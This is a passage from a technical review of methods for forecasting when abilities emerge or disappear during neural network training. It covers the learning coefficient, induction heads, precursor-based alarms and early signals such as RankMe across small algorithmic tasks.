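The estimates are also uncertain. Carroll and colleagues set nβ to 30, whereas the recommended n/log n is about 148 even if n is only one training batch of 1,024 sequences. The sampler had not fully settled for the final checkpoints with small pools, which are used to represent the memorising predictor. Explaining a run with 64 rules also requires the complexity of ridge under a loss computed on those 64 rules, but the estimate comes from networks trained on far larger pools.

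Tracking the LLC through each run avoids some of these problems. For the smaller intermediate pools, the LLC jumped around the step with the lowest error on new rules, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For the larger ones, the jump was weak or missing. By then the LLC was falling in all the networks, perhaps because many internal weights were collapsing to zero, which could have hidden a jump.

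The task-diversity threshold is harder to explain. According to the free energy formula, any finite pool should eventually favour the memorising predictor, because its loss is lower. Networks with 362 or more rules never switched. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons:

- **Capacity:** The network may be too small to memorise that many rules. Smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds, but 362 rules contain only 2,896 coefficients, a tiny number beside 2.65 million parameters.
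- **Training time:** The runs may have been too short. But near the threshold the error on new rules was lowest at about step 30,000, long before the end.
- **Loss of flexibility:** The collapse of internal weights may make later changes difficult.
- **Gradient training:** It may simply not follow the Bayesian formula.

They reach no conclusion. They also assume that the constant terms in the free energy cancel, which they did not in the toy autoencoder.

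There is some evidence for a capacity limit from a related task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a pool of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Networks trained on small pools memorised the chains, while those trained on large pools kept generalising. At intermediate pool sizes, the networks generalised for a while and then memorised. The generalising period roughly quadrupled each time K's distance from the upper boundary of this intermediate range halved. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary to a race between circuits that form at different speeds, and the upper one to a limit on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. If they are right, more training would never remove the ability to generalise above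 that limit, contrary to what the free energy formula implies.

### Ability need not rise as loss falls

In the run with 32 rules, the network could handle new rules at step 3,180 but not at step 150,000, although its loss on the training distribution was lower at the later step. A loss threshold could describe how the ability arrived but not how it disappeared, because in the loss-threshold account of exam scores, an ability never fades once the loss has passed the threshold.

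A defender of the loss threshold can reply that the training loss is measured on rules from the pool, while the ability concerns new rules. Loss measured on new rules would rise as the ability faded, so it would track the ability again.

The loss on new rules is the same as the score on the task, so it can't serve as a forecast of that score. A loss threshold is useful to a forecaster because it uses the loss on text like the training text to predict the score on something different, such as exam questions. Ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem here, because the memorising predictor also has the lower loss on held-out sequences whose rules come from the training pool.

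The better defence is that web text is extremely varied, which may put language models on the large-M side of the threshold, where the ability lasts. This could be why Du and colleagues saw scores that kept improving. But a forecaster would have to know how varied the examples of a particular skill are, and the variety of the whole corpus is a poor guide to that. Language models can also lose abilities, as a small one does late in training in the next case.

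Simpler models show the same divergence. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the calculated training loss falls regardless of task diversity, but the test loss rises with 10 tasks and falls with 100.

A smoother metric would not remove the effect, because squared error is already continuous. On new rules, the error falls and then rises. Counting a network as able whenever its error is below some cut-off would make the ability appear to switch on and later off, but the error would rise with or without the cut-off. A smooth score on rules from the pool would not show this rise, so the evaluator needs to score sequences from new rules to detect it.

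Suppose a forecaster had watched the run with 32 rules up to step 3,000. A scaling law would have correctly predicted a lower training loss. A loss threshold would have wrongly implied that the network would keep its ability to handle new rules, and so would extending the curve of squared error on new rules, which had not yet turned upwards. If the forecaster had known both solutions, the tradeoff between loss and λ would have implied that the ability would eventually disappear, but not when.

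### One solution or two?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why the ability appears and then disappears without assuming that different solutions compete. They studied kernel regression, which forms no circuits and predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples through a fixed measure of similarity. When it was trained on a pool of 16 rules, its error on new rules also fell and then rose, while its error on the pool's rules fell throughout.

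In their account, the model learns the memorising predictor gradually, starting with the simplest polynomial terms. It first learns the average of the pool's rules. Terms up to degree three then bring it close to ridge regression, and higher-degree terms move its predictions towards individual rules in the pool. Ridge regression is therefore an intermediate stage in learning the memorising predictor. Turnbull and Simon derived these curves without fitting them to training runs, and they matched experiments with up to 50,000 examples. They extended the theory to a trillion examples, far beyond what they could test.

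This agrees with Carroll and colleagues that simpler computations come first, but it doesn't require a jump from one region of parameter space to another. It also emphasises how closely the distribution of rules resembles a normal one, rather than the number of rules. Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the higher-order statistics of the pool of rules, the features that distinguish it from a normal distribution, while keeping the number of rules fixed. A supporter of the tradeoff could answer that a model gains less by memorising such a pool. Separate solutions do seem to exist in the Markov chain task, where Gibson and colleagues traced generalising and memorising to different circuits.

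### Predicting when the switch happens

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, keep the two solutions and turn the tradeoff into numbers. They treat a network's output as a weighted average of a generalising predictor and a memorising one, which in the regression task are the two solutions above. The weight on the memorising predictor is an S-shaped function of

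η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training distribution. The weight is one half when η = 0.

ΔK is the complexity penalty, log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β). Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, attached any data it needs, such as the table of rules, and compressed the result with several standard compression tools. K is the smallest compressed size in bits. K_mem grows with the number of rules in the pool because the table gets longer.

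The three constants are fitted. γ sets how fast evidence builds up, α makes later steps count for less, and β converts bits into a penalty that suits the network. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on regression, classification and predicting which type of ball comes next from an urn. They fitted it separately for each of 72 combinations of task and settings, each with 11 training runs on pools of different sizes. They used 80% of the pairs of training step and pool size for fitting and held out the rest.

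In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on average (R² = 0.97). The weight it gave to the memorising predictor had a correlation of 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. Removing α made the predicted memorisation too fast, and removing β made the complexity penalty too harsh. These are good results for a formula with three constants, but the held-out points come from the same range of steps and pool sizes as the fitted ones, so predicting them is closer to interpolation than to forecasting a new run.

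A harder test is the date of the switch, which follows from setting η to zero:

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch come four times later. As predicted, the switch in the urn task came disproportionately later as the number of urns grew. However, the last two switches did not fit the predicted curve, because the networks were moving towards memorising more slowly than the formula implies. Wurgaft and colleagues ran this test with a learning rate that decays during training, since networks with a constant rate tended to stop partway. In regression, decay helped with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

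The formula also doesn't explain how a network acquires the ability, so it can forecast the ability's disappearance but not its emergence. At N = 0 it gives nearly all the weight to the generalising predictor whenever the memorising one is much more complex, which would mean an untrained network already generalises. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only after a minimum amount of training, once a mixture of the two predictors describes the network well.

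They disagree with Raventós and colleagues, who had claimed that above the task-diversity threshold a transformer only gets closer to ridge regression. In regression runs with 256 and 512 rules, the outputs moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor, but faster towards the memorising one, so the relative distance kept shifting towards memorising while the network still generalised. This shift could serve as an early warning, but only for someone who can write down both predictors. It also suggests that some networks above the apparent threshold would switch to memorising if trained long enough, but it does not rule out the storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose.

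The two complexity measures have different strengths:

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity measure | LLC of a trained network | Compressed size of a program |
| Requirements | Weights of networks that have reached each solution | A program for each solution, and outputs from some training runs |
| Penalty as training continues | Grows as log n | Stays fixed |
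| Constants fitted to the network's outputs | None | α, β and γ |
| Forecast | Which solution comes first | Outputs during training, and the step of the switch |

Wurgaft and colleagues can calculate K for a pool of any size before training a network on it. Carroll and colleagues can estimate the λ of memorising a pool only from a network that has memorised it. To forecast the run with 128 rules, they would have to finish that run first or extrapolate from smaller pools, but their estimates stopped rising at M = 32.

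The compressed size does not depend on the network. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformer's layers, it memorised more readily, and they had to fit a smaller β to match. In three classification settings, they also manually multiplied the size of the generalising program by five, because the compressed sizes did not reflect how easily a transformer memorises a few items. The LLC is estimated from the trained weights, so it can reflect such differences without a correction. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that measures of this kind could improve their model, but neither group has put LLC estimates into the formula for N*.

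## Induction heads: which signal gives warning?

If a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", then "Dursley" is a good guess the next time "Mrs" comes up. Induction heads are the attention heads in a transformer that supply such guesses. Given a sequence A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens, an induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next.

Researchers test for the ability with a random string of tokens followed by a copy of itself, which no model can have memorised. The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head gives, at each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1.

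Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced the ability to two heads in different layers. When B follows A in the text, the first, a previous-token head, copies information about A into B's position. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to the position carrying that information and copies B to the output. A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers, and the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads. To check that the first step was the obstacle, they changed the architecture so that a single head could also match on the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

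"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change also produced a small bump in the average loss, which is unusual because most single abilities are too rare to affect that average. Some predictions got worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models put too little probability on the first "Mrs Potter".

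The link between induction heads and in-context learning is well supported in small models, where removing the heads removes much of the in-context learning. In large models, the evidence is that the two appear at about the same time, based on only 15 checkpoints per model. Yin and Steinhardt have since found that a different set of heads contributes most to in-context learning when a prompt contains worked examples of a task. Predicting when induction heads will form is therefore not enough to predict in-context learning as a whole.

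### Stages in the learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters, which ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Like the smallest models that Olsson and colleagues studied, it had only attention layers. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the LLC curve was briefly level, then looked for changes in the network within each stage.

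| Training steps | What changed in the network |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

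The first four stages appeared in all five seeds they trained. In three of the five, the last stage split further.

Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the LLC stages "coincide" with the changes in behaviour, not that the LLC moves first, and Howe describes their method as detecting stages in retrospect. Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates from the whole run and looked for points where its slope was near zero. Someone following the run live could not tell a pause from the end of a trend until later checkpoints came in. The boundaries also depend on how much the curve is smoothed and how close to zero the slope must be.

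The fall in the LLC estimate during the third stage could have given about 2,000 steps' warning of induction heads, since it began at step 6,500 and the heads began to form only at step 8,500. But previous-token heads were strengthening over the same period, and some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token during the second stage. The composition score, which measures how much one head uses another's output, had also begun to rise in the second stage for the pairs of heads that later formed the circuit. Anyone who knew which heads to watch therefore had a signal at least as early as the LLC.

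The fall in the LLC is not specific to induction either. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, and its LLC estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss. They note the resemblance to the two-layer model's third stage. But a one-layer model cannot form the induction circuit, and this one instead got better at predicting common token sequences. Treating any fall in the LLC as a warning of induction heads would have given a false alarm here.

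As with the toy autoencoder, the free energy formula doesn't explain the fall in λ, because a switch that lowers the loss has a critical sample size only if λ rises. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories don't account for these stages, and suggest that interaction between the heads may be involved.

It is also possible that the true λ did not fall. The reported settings are an nβ of about 22 and localising strengths γ of 100 and 200. For the one-weight valley with loss w², γ = 100 gives an estimate of about 0.15 instead of 0.5, and the error depends on how steep the valley is. An estimate made with these settings can therefore fall because some directions have become less steep, even if no exponent has changed.

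### Timing from the training recipe

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast when induction heads form before training begins. (An earlier version, by Aoyama and Wilcox, has the title *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*.) They trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They dated the emergence of induction heads by the first bend in the prefix-matching score, and fitted

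steps to emergence = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62), with T ≈ 574,000.

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Quadrupling the batch cuts the number of steps by 40% but multiplies the number of tokens by 2.4, so induction heads form earlier when measured in steps and later when measured in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

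Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and repeating six of the settings with two more seeds changed the results little. The correlation is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers, but the settings span such a wide range that it can be high even if individual forecasts are off by a factor of two. For example, Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. The formula predicts about 820 million tokens for this setting, but Howe first found the ability at about 2.1 billion.

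The formula is less accurate for a model trained with a different recipe. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in a two-layer transformer trained on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. The formula predicts emergence at about step 1,400, but the model's induction heads formed from step 8,500, about six times as many steps as predicted. The model had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens instead of about 50,000, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which Howe's experiments show to matter. The exponents may hold more widely than T does, but a developer with a new recipe would need to observe a run or two before trusting either.

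The same paper also examines whether induction heads form at all, using two statistics of the training text. The frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after the text has already contained A followed by some other token B. The reliability is how often B follows again. Aoyama and colleagues generated text with the word-pair statistics of real web pages but with chosen values for both, and trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

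reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

According to the fit, induction heads need a reliability of about 37% to form at a frequency of 10%, and about 89% at a frequency of 1%. The fit is slightly too strict, because heads formed at a frequency of 10% with a reliability of 30%. Reliability matters more than the number of repeats. Text with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% completes a repeated pair in 9% of positions, as does text with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, but induction heads formed only in the first case.

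A developer could use a rule like this to predict that an ability will never appear, which none of the loss-based methods can do. But repetition alone was not enough. When each token was independent of the previous one, the prefix-matching score stayed low even with both statistics at 90%, although other measures showed some copying.

### An alarm from the precursor

The recipe formula gives the same date for every seed. Howe asked whether watching a particular run could improve its predicted date, and chose the previous-token head as the signal because the induction head depends on it.

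The 30 transformers described earlier were two-layer models trained on an artificial language, in which the next token depends on the current one and stretches of text recur within a sequence. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats on two evaluations in a row. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The alarm went off when a previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10, which happened 825 to 1,125 steps before the ability appeared in every run.

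The loss rule gave a median of 50 steps' notice, against 975 for the precursor. Even 50 overstates the warning a real forecaster would get, because Howe chose the loss threshold, 2.077, after seeing the results. Despite that advantage, the rule came 25 steps late in at least one run. The loss drops when the model starts to copy, so a loss threshold detects the change while it is happening. A third signal, the slight improvement in copying before the jump, was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (rank correlation −0.03), so an evaluator who followed only the model's answers, however finely scored, could not have predicted its timing.

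To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe trained 15 more runs that could not acquire the ability, ten on the same language without repetition and five with a single layer. The precursor rule gave no alarm in any of them. Howe had expected false alarms in the ten runs without repetition, but previous-token heads did not form in those runs, because without repetition the current token in this simple language contains everything needed to predict the next.

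Howe used the first 15 seeds to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, then applied it to the other 15. The tests that followed were blind, with the rule fixed in the public code repository before the new runs existed.

| Test | Forecast interval after an alarm at step t | Seeds inside the interval | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out seeds, same configuration | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
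| Wider model, less repetition | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New table of token pairs | t + 825 to t + 1,125 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | 1.11t to 1.36t | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The language in the third row, which Howe calls entirely different, comes from the same generator with a different random seed, so the change is milder than that description suggests.

The last row uses a different interval because Howe had meanwhile shown that the fixed one fails when training settings change. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long, so a forecast of about 975 steps after the alarm would have been more than 1,000 steps too early. The ratio of the alarm step to the emergence step varied less. Its median across 80 runs was 84%, which means that the ability appears at about 1.19 times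 the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 implies emergence at around step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800.

That interval is wide. In the original 30 runs, the ability appeared within a span of 1,750 steps, and the interval for a typical alarm in those runs covers about 1,350. For a recipe that one has already run several times, the interval adds little to the usual range. It is more useful for a new recipe, where no usual range exists. The ratios observed in the blind test, from 1.16 to 1.23, suggest that a narrower interval would also have worked. Nobody knows why the ratio should be constant, though Howe hypothesizes that different things the network could learn compete for the same gradient.

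### A language built to fool the alarm

Howe then tried to make the precursor rule fail with a "trap" language, in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even where nothing repeats. Training on this language therefore favors previous-token heads whether or not the network can form induction heads. In ten runs where induction could not form, the rule gave ten false alarms, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

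This is probably closer to ordinary text, where the previous token nearly always helps predict the next one. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, attention to the previous token also began to rise while the model was learning common token sequences, long before induction. The absence of false alarms in the simpler language is therefore weak evidence of how the bare rule would perform on a real model.

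Howe fixes this by requiring both the precursor and the first slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither signal is reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave false alarms in two runs of ten. Together they gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful seeds perfectly, with a median of 1,900 steps' notice. The combined rule gave no false alarms in any of the study's 33 blocked runs, but with that many runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Some of the 33 were also one-layer models, which are easy cases.

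All of this comes from one independent author and concerns one ability, in two-layer models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Howe registered the predictions in the author's own repository, not with a third party. The preprint is unusually open about failed predictions, and Howe lists the obstacles to applying the method to a frontier model. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows the precursor circuit, and a laboratory that trains one enormous model has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

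### Public models, and one that lost the ability

The precursor also came first in three families of public models. In the Pythia models, at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37 while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint examined, the induction score was 0.93, and repetition improved predictions by 9.7 nats, up from 0.022. This improvement is measured in log-probability, a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump. But the number of training tokens had doubled between the two checkpoints, so the rise could have been more gradual than it looks.

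In two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head also appeared before copying. The older model had the head at 8 billion tokens and passed the 2-nat criterion for copying by 12 billion. The newer one had the head at 1 billion tokens but could not yet copy, and it could copy at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead time. The results cast further doubt on forecasting from the recipe alone, since Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because they believed the change was probably over by its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens.

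Pythia with 70 million parameters later lost much of the ability, and its best induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. The larger Pythia model that Howe plots beside it shows no such fall. In the regression task, a network lost an ability because a more accurate solution replaced the one that provided it. Nobody has shown that this happened in Pythia, and estimating the LLC before and after the fall would be one way to check. None of the forecasts here covers the loss of an ability, because the recipe formula and the precursor rule both predict its first appearance.

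### How much data a head needs

Two 2026 papers calculate the amount of data at which attention heads should form, a quantity similar to the critical sample size for the toy autoencoder.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study the copying step that a previous-token head performs. Their network has one attention layer with one head, and at each position in a sequence of random tokens it has to output the previous token. They work out the Bayesian posterior over the head's attention pattern (how much each position attends to every other) by averaging over all the weights that produce the pattern. The pattern's free energy is the negative logarithm of this posterior, and it again weighs fit against complexity.

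Chen and colleagues had to find the autoencoder's competing solutions one by one, but here they follow from the task's symmetry. Because no position is special, the calculation reduces to two patterns, attending to every position equally and attending only to the previous token. With softmax attention, which most transformers use, the free energy has a minimum for each pattern. Near 300 training sequences, the minimum for the previous-token pattern becomes the lower one, so the preferred pattern changes abruptly. The loss drops abruptly at the same point.

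This jump does not occur with linear attention, a simplified kind that theorists often study. The head first learns to attend to everything equally, then gradually shifts towards the previous token. How sharply an ability emerges can therefore depend on one function in the architecture, even when the task and the final solution are the same. Lavie and colleagues checked the transition by sampling from the posterior and by training networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, on datasets of different sizes.

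The figure of 300 applies to their setting and is not a forecast for language models, because they reward the head directly for copying the previous token. Language model training doesn't do this, and the head's usefulness depends on how later layers use its output, as Howe's runs without repetition showed. The theory also assumes a very wide network and noisy targets. Within those limits, it is useful for forecasting because it predicts from the task and architecture how much data the ability needs to appear, without requiring a run in which it has already appeared.

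Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study when several heads take on different jobs. They first trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on fixed datasets of increasing size, with five runs per size. They measured how often the best head connects a word to the word that governs it grammatically. This rate rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. They used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the result concerns the number of different examples rather than training time.

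They then solved a much simpler model. One token in each sequence carries a signal made up of several hidden features, the other tokens are noise, and a few heads have to find the signal. The result depends on the ratio α of the number of sequences to the dimension of a token. At certain values of α the test error has a kink, where a head starts to line up with one of the features. If the features differ in strength, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest, each at its own critical α. Someone who knew the strengths could forecast the order and the amount of data needed for each.

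The derivation relies on a method from statistical physics that has not been proved valid for this kind of problem, though simulations with 2,000 dimensions agreed with it. For BERT, Catteau and colleagues claim only a resemblance, because nobody knows the strength of a grammatical relation in the sense the theory needs. They also found that with little data and a weak penalty on large weights, the heads become different from each other by fitting noise, before any of them has learned a feature. Differences between heads could therefore be a misleading early signal.

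Both theories concern the number of examples, while the warning signals above concern training steps. Catteau and colleagues connect the two in their solvable model for online learning, where every step uses fresh examples, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps. They show how the critical amounts of data correspond to the times at which heads specialise. No comparable result exists yet for induction heads in a language model.

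### Order, time and the part of the LLC

For induction heads, the order of events is the easiest thing to forecast. The mechanism implies that the previous-token head comes first, and it did in every case above. The stages in the LLC curve show the same order, but Hoogland and colleagues used other measurements, several from earlier work on induction, to establish what happened in each stage. The LLC curve alone would have shown a rise or a fall, but not which ability was coming.

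Before the run starts, the recipe formula can roughly predict when induction heads will form. The precursor predicts this more precisely, but only once most of the wait is over. Neither method uses a complexity estimate. Nobody has calculated λ for a network with and without an induction circuit and derived a critical sample size from the difference, as Chen and colleagues did for the polygons. Lavie and colleagues come closest, but they calculate the posterior directly.

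Howe's alarm relies on research from years ago that worked out how induction heads function. Estimating the LLC takes only the weights and the training data, and the estimate moved while the circuit was forming. The LLC could therefore be a better starting point for abilities whose mechanism nobody understands, if its signal comes early enough and isn't also triggered by unrelated changes. The next case compares it with other signals on both criteria.

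Nobody has yet done this for induction heads. It would take a rule fixed in advance, many seeds, and blocked runs like Howe's. Computing the original LLC curve for the two-layer model took about 200 GPU hours, compared with 6 to train the model. Using fewer sampling chains, Hoogland and colleagues cut this to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, slightly more than training took. At that rate, computing curves for the first 45 of Howe's runs would take roughly 90 TPU hours.

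## Twenty-four algorithmic tasks: the learning coefficient against other early signals

Howe's alarm for induction heads works because researchers already knew which circuit to watch. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared the LLC with four other signals that don't require that knowledge, on 24 small tasks at once.

The tasks are of eight kinds, each at three levels of difficulty: copying a list of digits, reversing it, sorting it, comparing two numbers, finding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones (parity), addition, multiplication, and finding the remainder after a division (modular arithmetic). Addition, for example, uses numbers of one, two or three digits. Billa trained one transformer at each of five sizes, from 405,000 parameters in two layers to 85 million in twelve. Every batch mixed the 24 tasks in equal shares, and the loss counted only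 the characters of the answer.

A task counts as emerged once accuracy on 1,000 test questions stays above 0.1 for five checkpoints in a row. All 24 tasks emerged in all five models, for a total of 120 events. Billa estimates that the number of independent events is closer to 40, because the three levels of a task resemble each other, as do models of neighbouring sizes.

Billa justifies the low accuracy threshold of 0.1 by arguing that a guessing model scores below 0.01. That is true of a model that outputs random characters, but not of one that has learned what an answer looks like. Parity has only two possible answers, so a model that always gives the same one is right about half the time. At the middle level of modular arithmetic, the divisors are 7, 11 and 13, so a model that answers with a random number below the divisor is right about 10% of the time, almost exactly the threshold. Some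 of the early events therefore probably mark when the model learned the answer format. The choice of threshold matters less for the slower tasks, whose emergence steps moved by less than 15% when Billa raised it to 0.5.

### The order changes with model size

Copying, reversing, comparing and parity emerged within 600 steps at the middle level in every model. The other four kinds took thousands of steps:

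| Middle level | 405,000 parameters | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 6,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Sorting | 9,000 | 7,500 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Multiplication | 19,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |

These figures come from Billa's complete list of events. His summary table is labeled as middle level, but its rows for modular arithmetic and multiplication mistakenly hold the values for the hardest level. It therefore gives 16,000 steps for modular arithmetic in the smallest model and 4,500 in the largest. In both sets of figures, addition comes before modular arithmetic in the smallest model and after it in the largest.

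No single ranking of the tasks by complexity can produce both orders. If each task had a fixed complexity and more complex tasks emerged later, a larger model could learn all of them sooner, but always in the same order. Fixed loss thresholds fail for the same reason. If addition has the higher threshold, every model reaches that threshold first as its loss falls.

The learning coefficient avoids this problem because λ belongs to a solution in a particular network, not to a task. In the toy autoencoder, the critical sample size n* followed from n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in loss). Suppose that learning either of two tasks, addition or modular arithmetic, lowers the average loss by 0.01. If learning addition raises λ by 10 in both a small network and a large one, n* for addition is about 9,100 in both. If learning modular arithmetic raises λ by 13 in the small network and 7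 in the large one, its n* is about 12,200 in the small network and 6,100 in the large one, so the order of the two tasks reverses. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones.

 Until somebody does, the free energy account allows a reversal but does not predict one.

The reversal was observed with only one run per model size. In Howe's 30 seeds, the latest emergence came 1.31 times as late as the earliest. That is close to the ratio of 8,000 steps to 6,000 (1.33), so another seed might have put modular arithmetic first in the smallest model too. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because sorting also overtook addition between the two smallest sizes, and both reversals recur at the hardest level.

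### Five signals and how often they came first

RankMe is the effective number of dimensions that a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, occupy. For each task, Billa ran 200 examples through the network and collected the final layer's activations in a table. The singular values of the table measure how far the activations spread along each independent direction. Dividing every singular value by their sum gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and

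RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ).

If the spread is equal along two directions and zero elsewhere, RankMe is 2. If one direction has 90% of the spread and another has 10%, it is 1.38.

The Fisher effective rank applies the same formula to the gradients of individual examples, so it counts the directions in which those gradients move the weights. The gradient covariance rank is a similar measure for the gradients of whole batches. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian measure how sharply the loss curves in its steepest directions.

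To decide whether a signal came before an ability, Billa took the change in each from one checkpoint to the next and shifted one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints. The signal counts as a precursor if the two series match best when the signal moves first, with a correlation above 0.3 in size. The rates for the smallest model were:

| Signal | Share of cases in which it came first | Seconds per checkpoint |
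| --- | --- | --- |
| RankMe | 86% | 1 |
| Fisher effective rank | About 62% | 85 |
| Gradient covariance rank | About 50% | 15 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | 17% | 30 |
| LLC | 0 of 24 | 11 |

The Hessian row may not be comparable with the others, because Billa calculated the Hessian on random web text, and in his appendix he associates the 17% with the Pythia language models.

The LLC changed at the same time as accuracy on 23 of the 24 tasks and after accuracy on the other, so it gave no early warning. The LLC was higher for harder tasks.

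RankMe came first by a median of about 700 steps. It came first in 87.5% of cases at the next size up, 37.5% at 7.4 million parameters and 25% at 25 million. Billa attributes the decline to the easy tasks, which larger models learn within the first few hundred steps, while RankMe is still falling for every task. On the hard tasks alone, he reports 100% for the two smallest models and 75% for the next two. The two rates for the 25-million-parameter model are inconsistent unless they cover different cases. Half of the eight kinds of task are hard, so if RankMe came first on three of those four, its overall rate must be at least 37.5%, not 25%.

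These rates also don't measure false alarms. Every task emerged in every model, so RankMe could never have moved without an ability following. Leaving one task out of the training mixture could have tested for this. The test is also retrospective, since it uses the whole run to find the best shift.

### Predicting the order from early RankMe

RankMe collapsed for every task in the first 200 steps, then partly recovered. The collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. The lowest value for modular arithmetic was about 2.1 on average and hardly varied across a 210-fold range of model sizes. It was about 3.9 for addition, 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting, and it rose with model size for the last two.

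Billa conjectures that this floor is the smallest number of dimensions the task needs. For instance, remainders can lie on a circle, which needs two dimensions. But the models reach the floor thousands of steps before they can do modular arithmetic at the middle or hardest level. At that point, a low RankMe may only mean that the network responds to nearly all the questions in the same way.

The floor's rank correlation with the order of emergence was between 0.57 and 0.90, depending on model size. Most of this correlation came from separating easy tasks from hard ones. For pairs with one easy and one hard task, the floor gave the right order 88% of the time, but anyone could have guessed that order from the task descriptions. It was right for 78% of pairs of hard tasks and 27% of pairs of easy tasks. Random guessing would give 50%.

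The 27% comes from an unfair test, because there was almost no order to predict. At the middle level, all four easy tasks emerged at step 200 in the largest model, so the result depends on how one counts ties.

The hardest test used pairs of tasks whose order reverses between model sizes, and the floor predicted the direction of the swap only 26% of the time. For addition and modular arithmetic, the averages and small spread that Billa reports imply that addition had the higher floor in all five models. The floor therefore ranked the two tasks the same way at every size and could not predict when they would change places.

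### Tracking a solution and forecasting its replacement

An LLC estimate at a checkpoint describes the network's solution at that moment. While the network still cannot add, the estimate describes a solution without addition, so one would expect it to change when the solution changes, as it did. Furman and Lau saw the same in deep linear networks, where each drop in training loss coincided with a rise in the estimated LLC. They note that the loss already shows the change in those networks. Billa contrasts his result with that of Hoogland and colleagues, saying they found that the LLC moves before behaviour, but they made no such claim.

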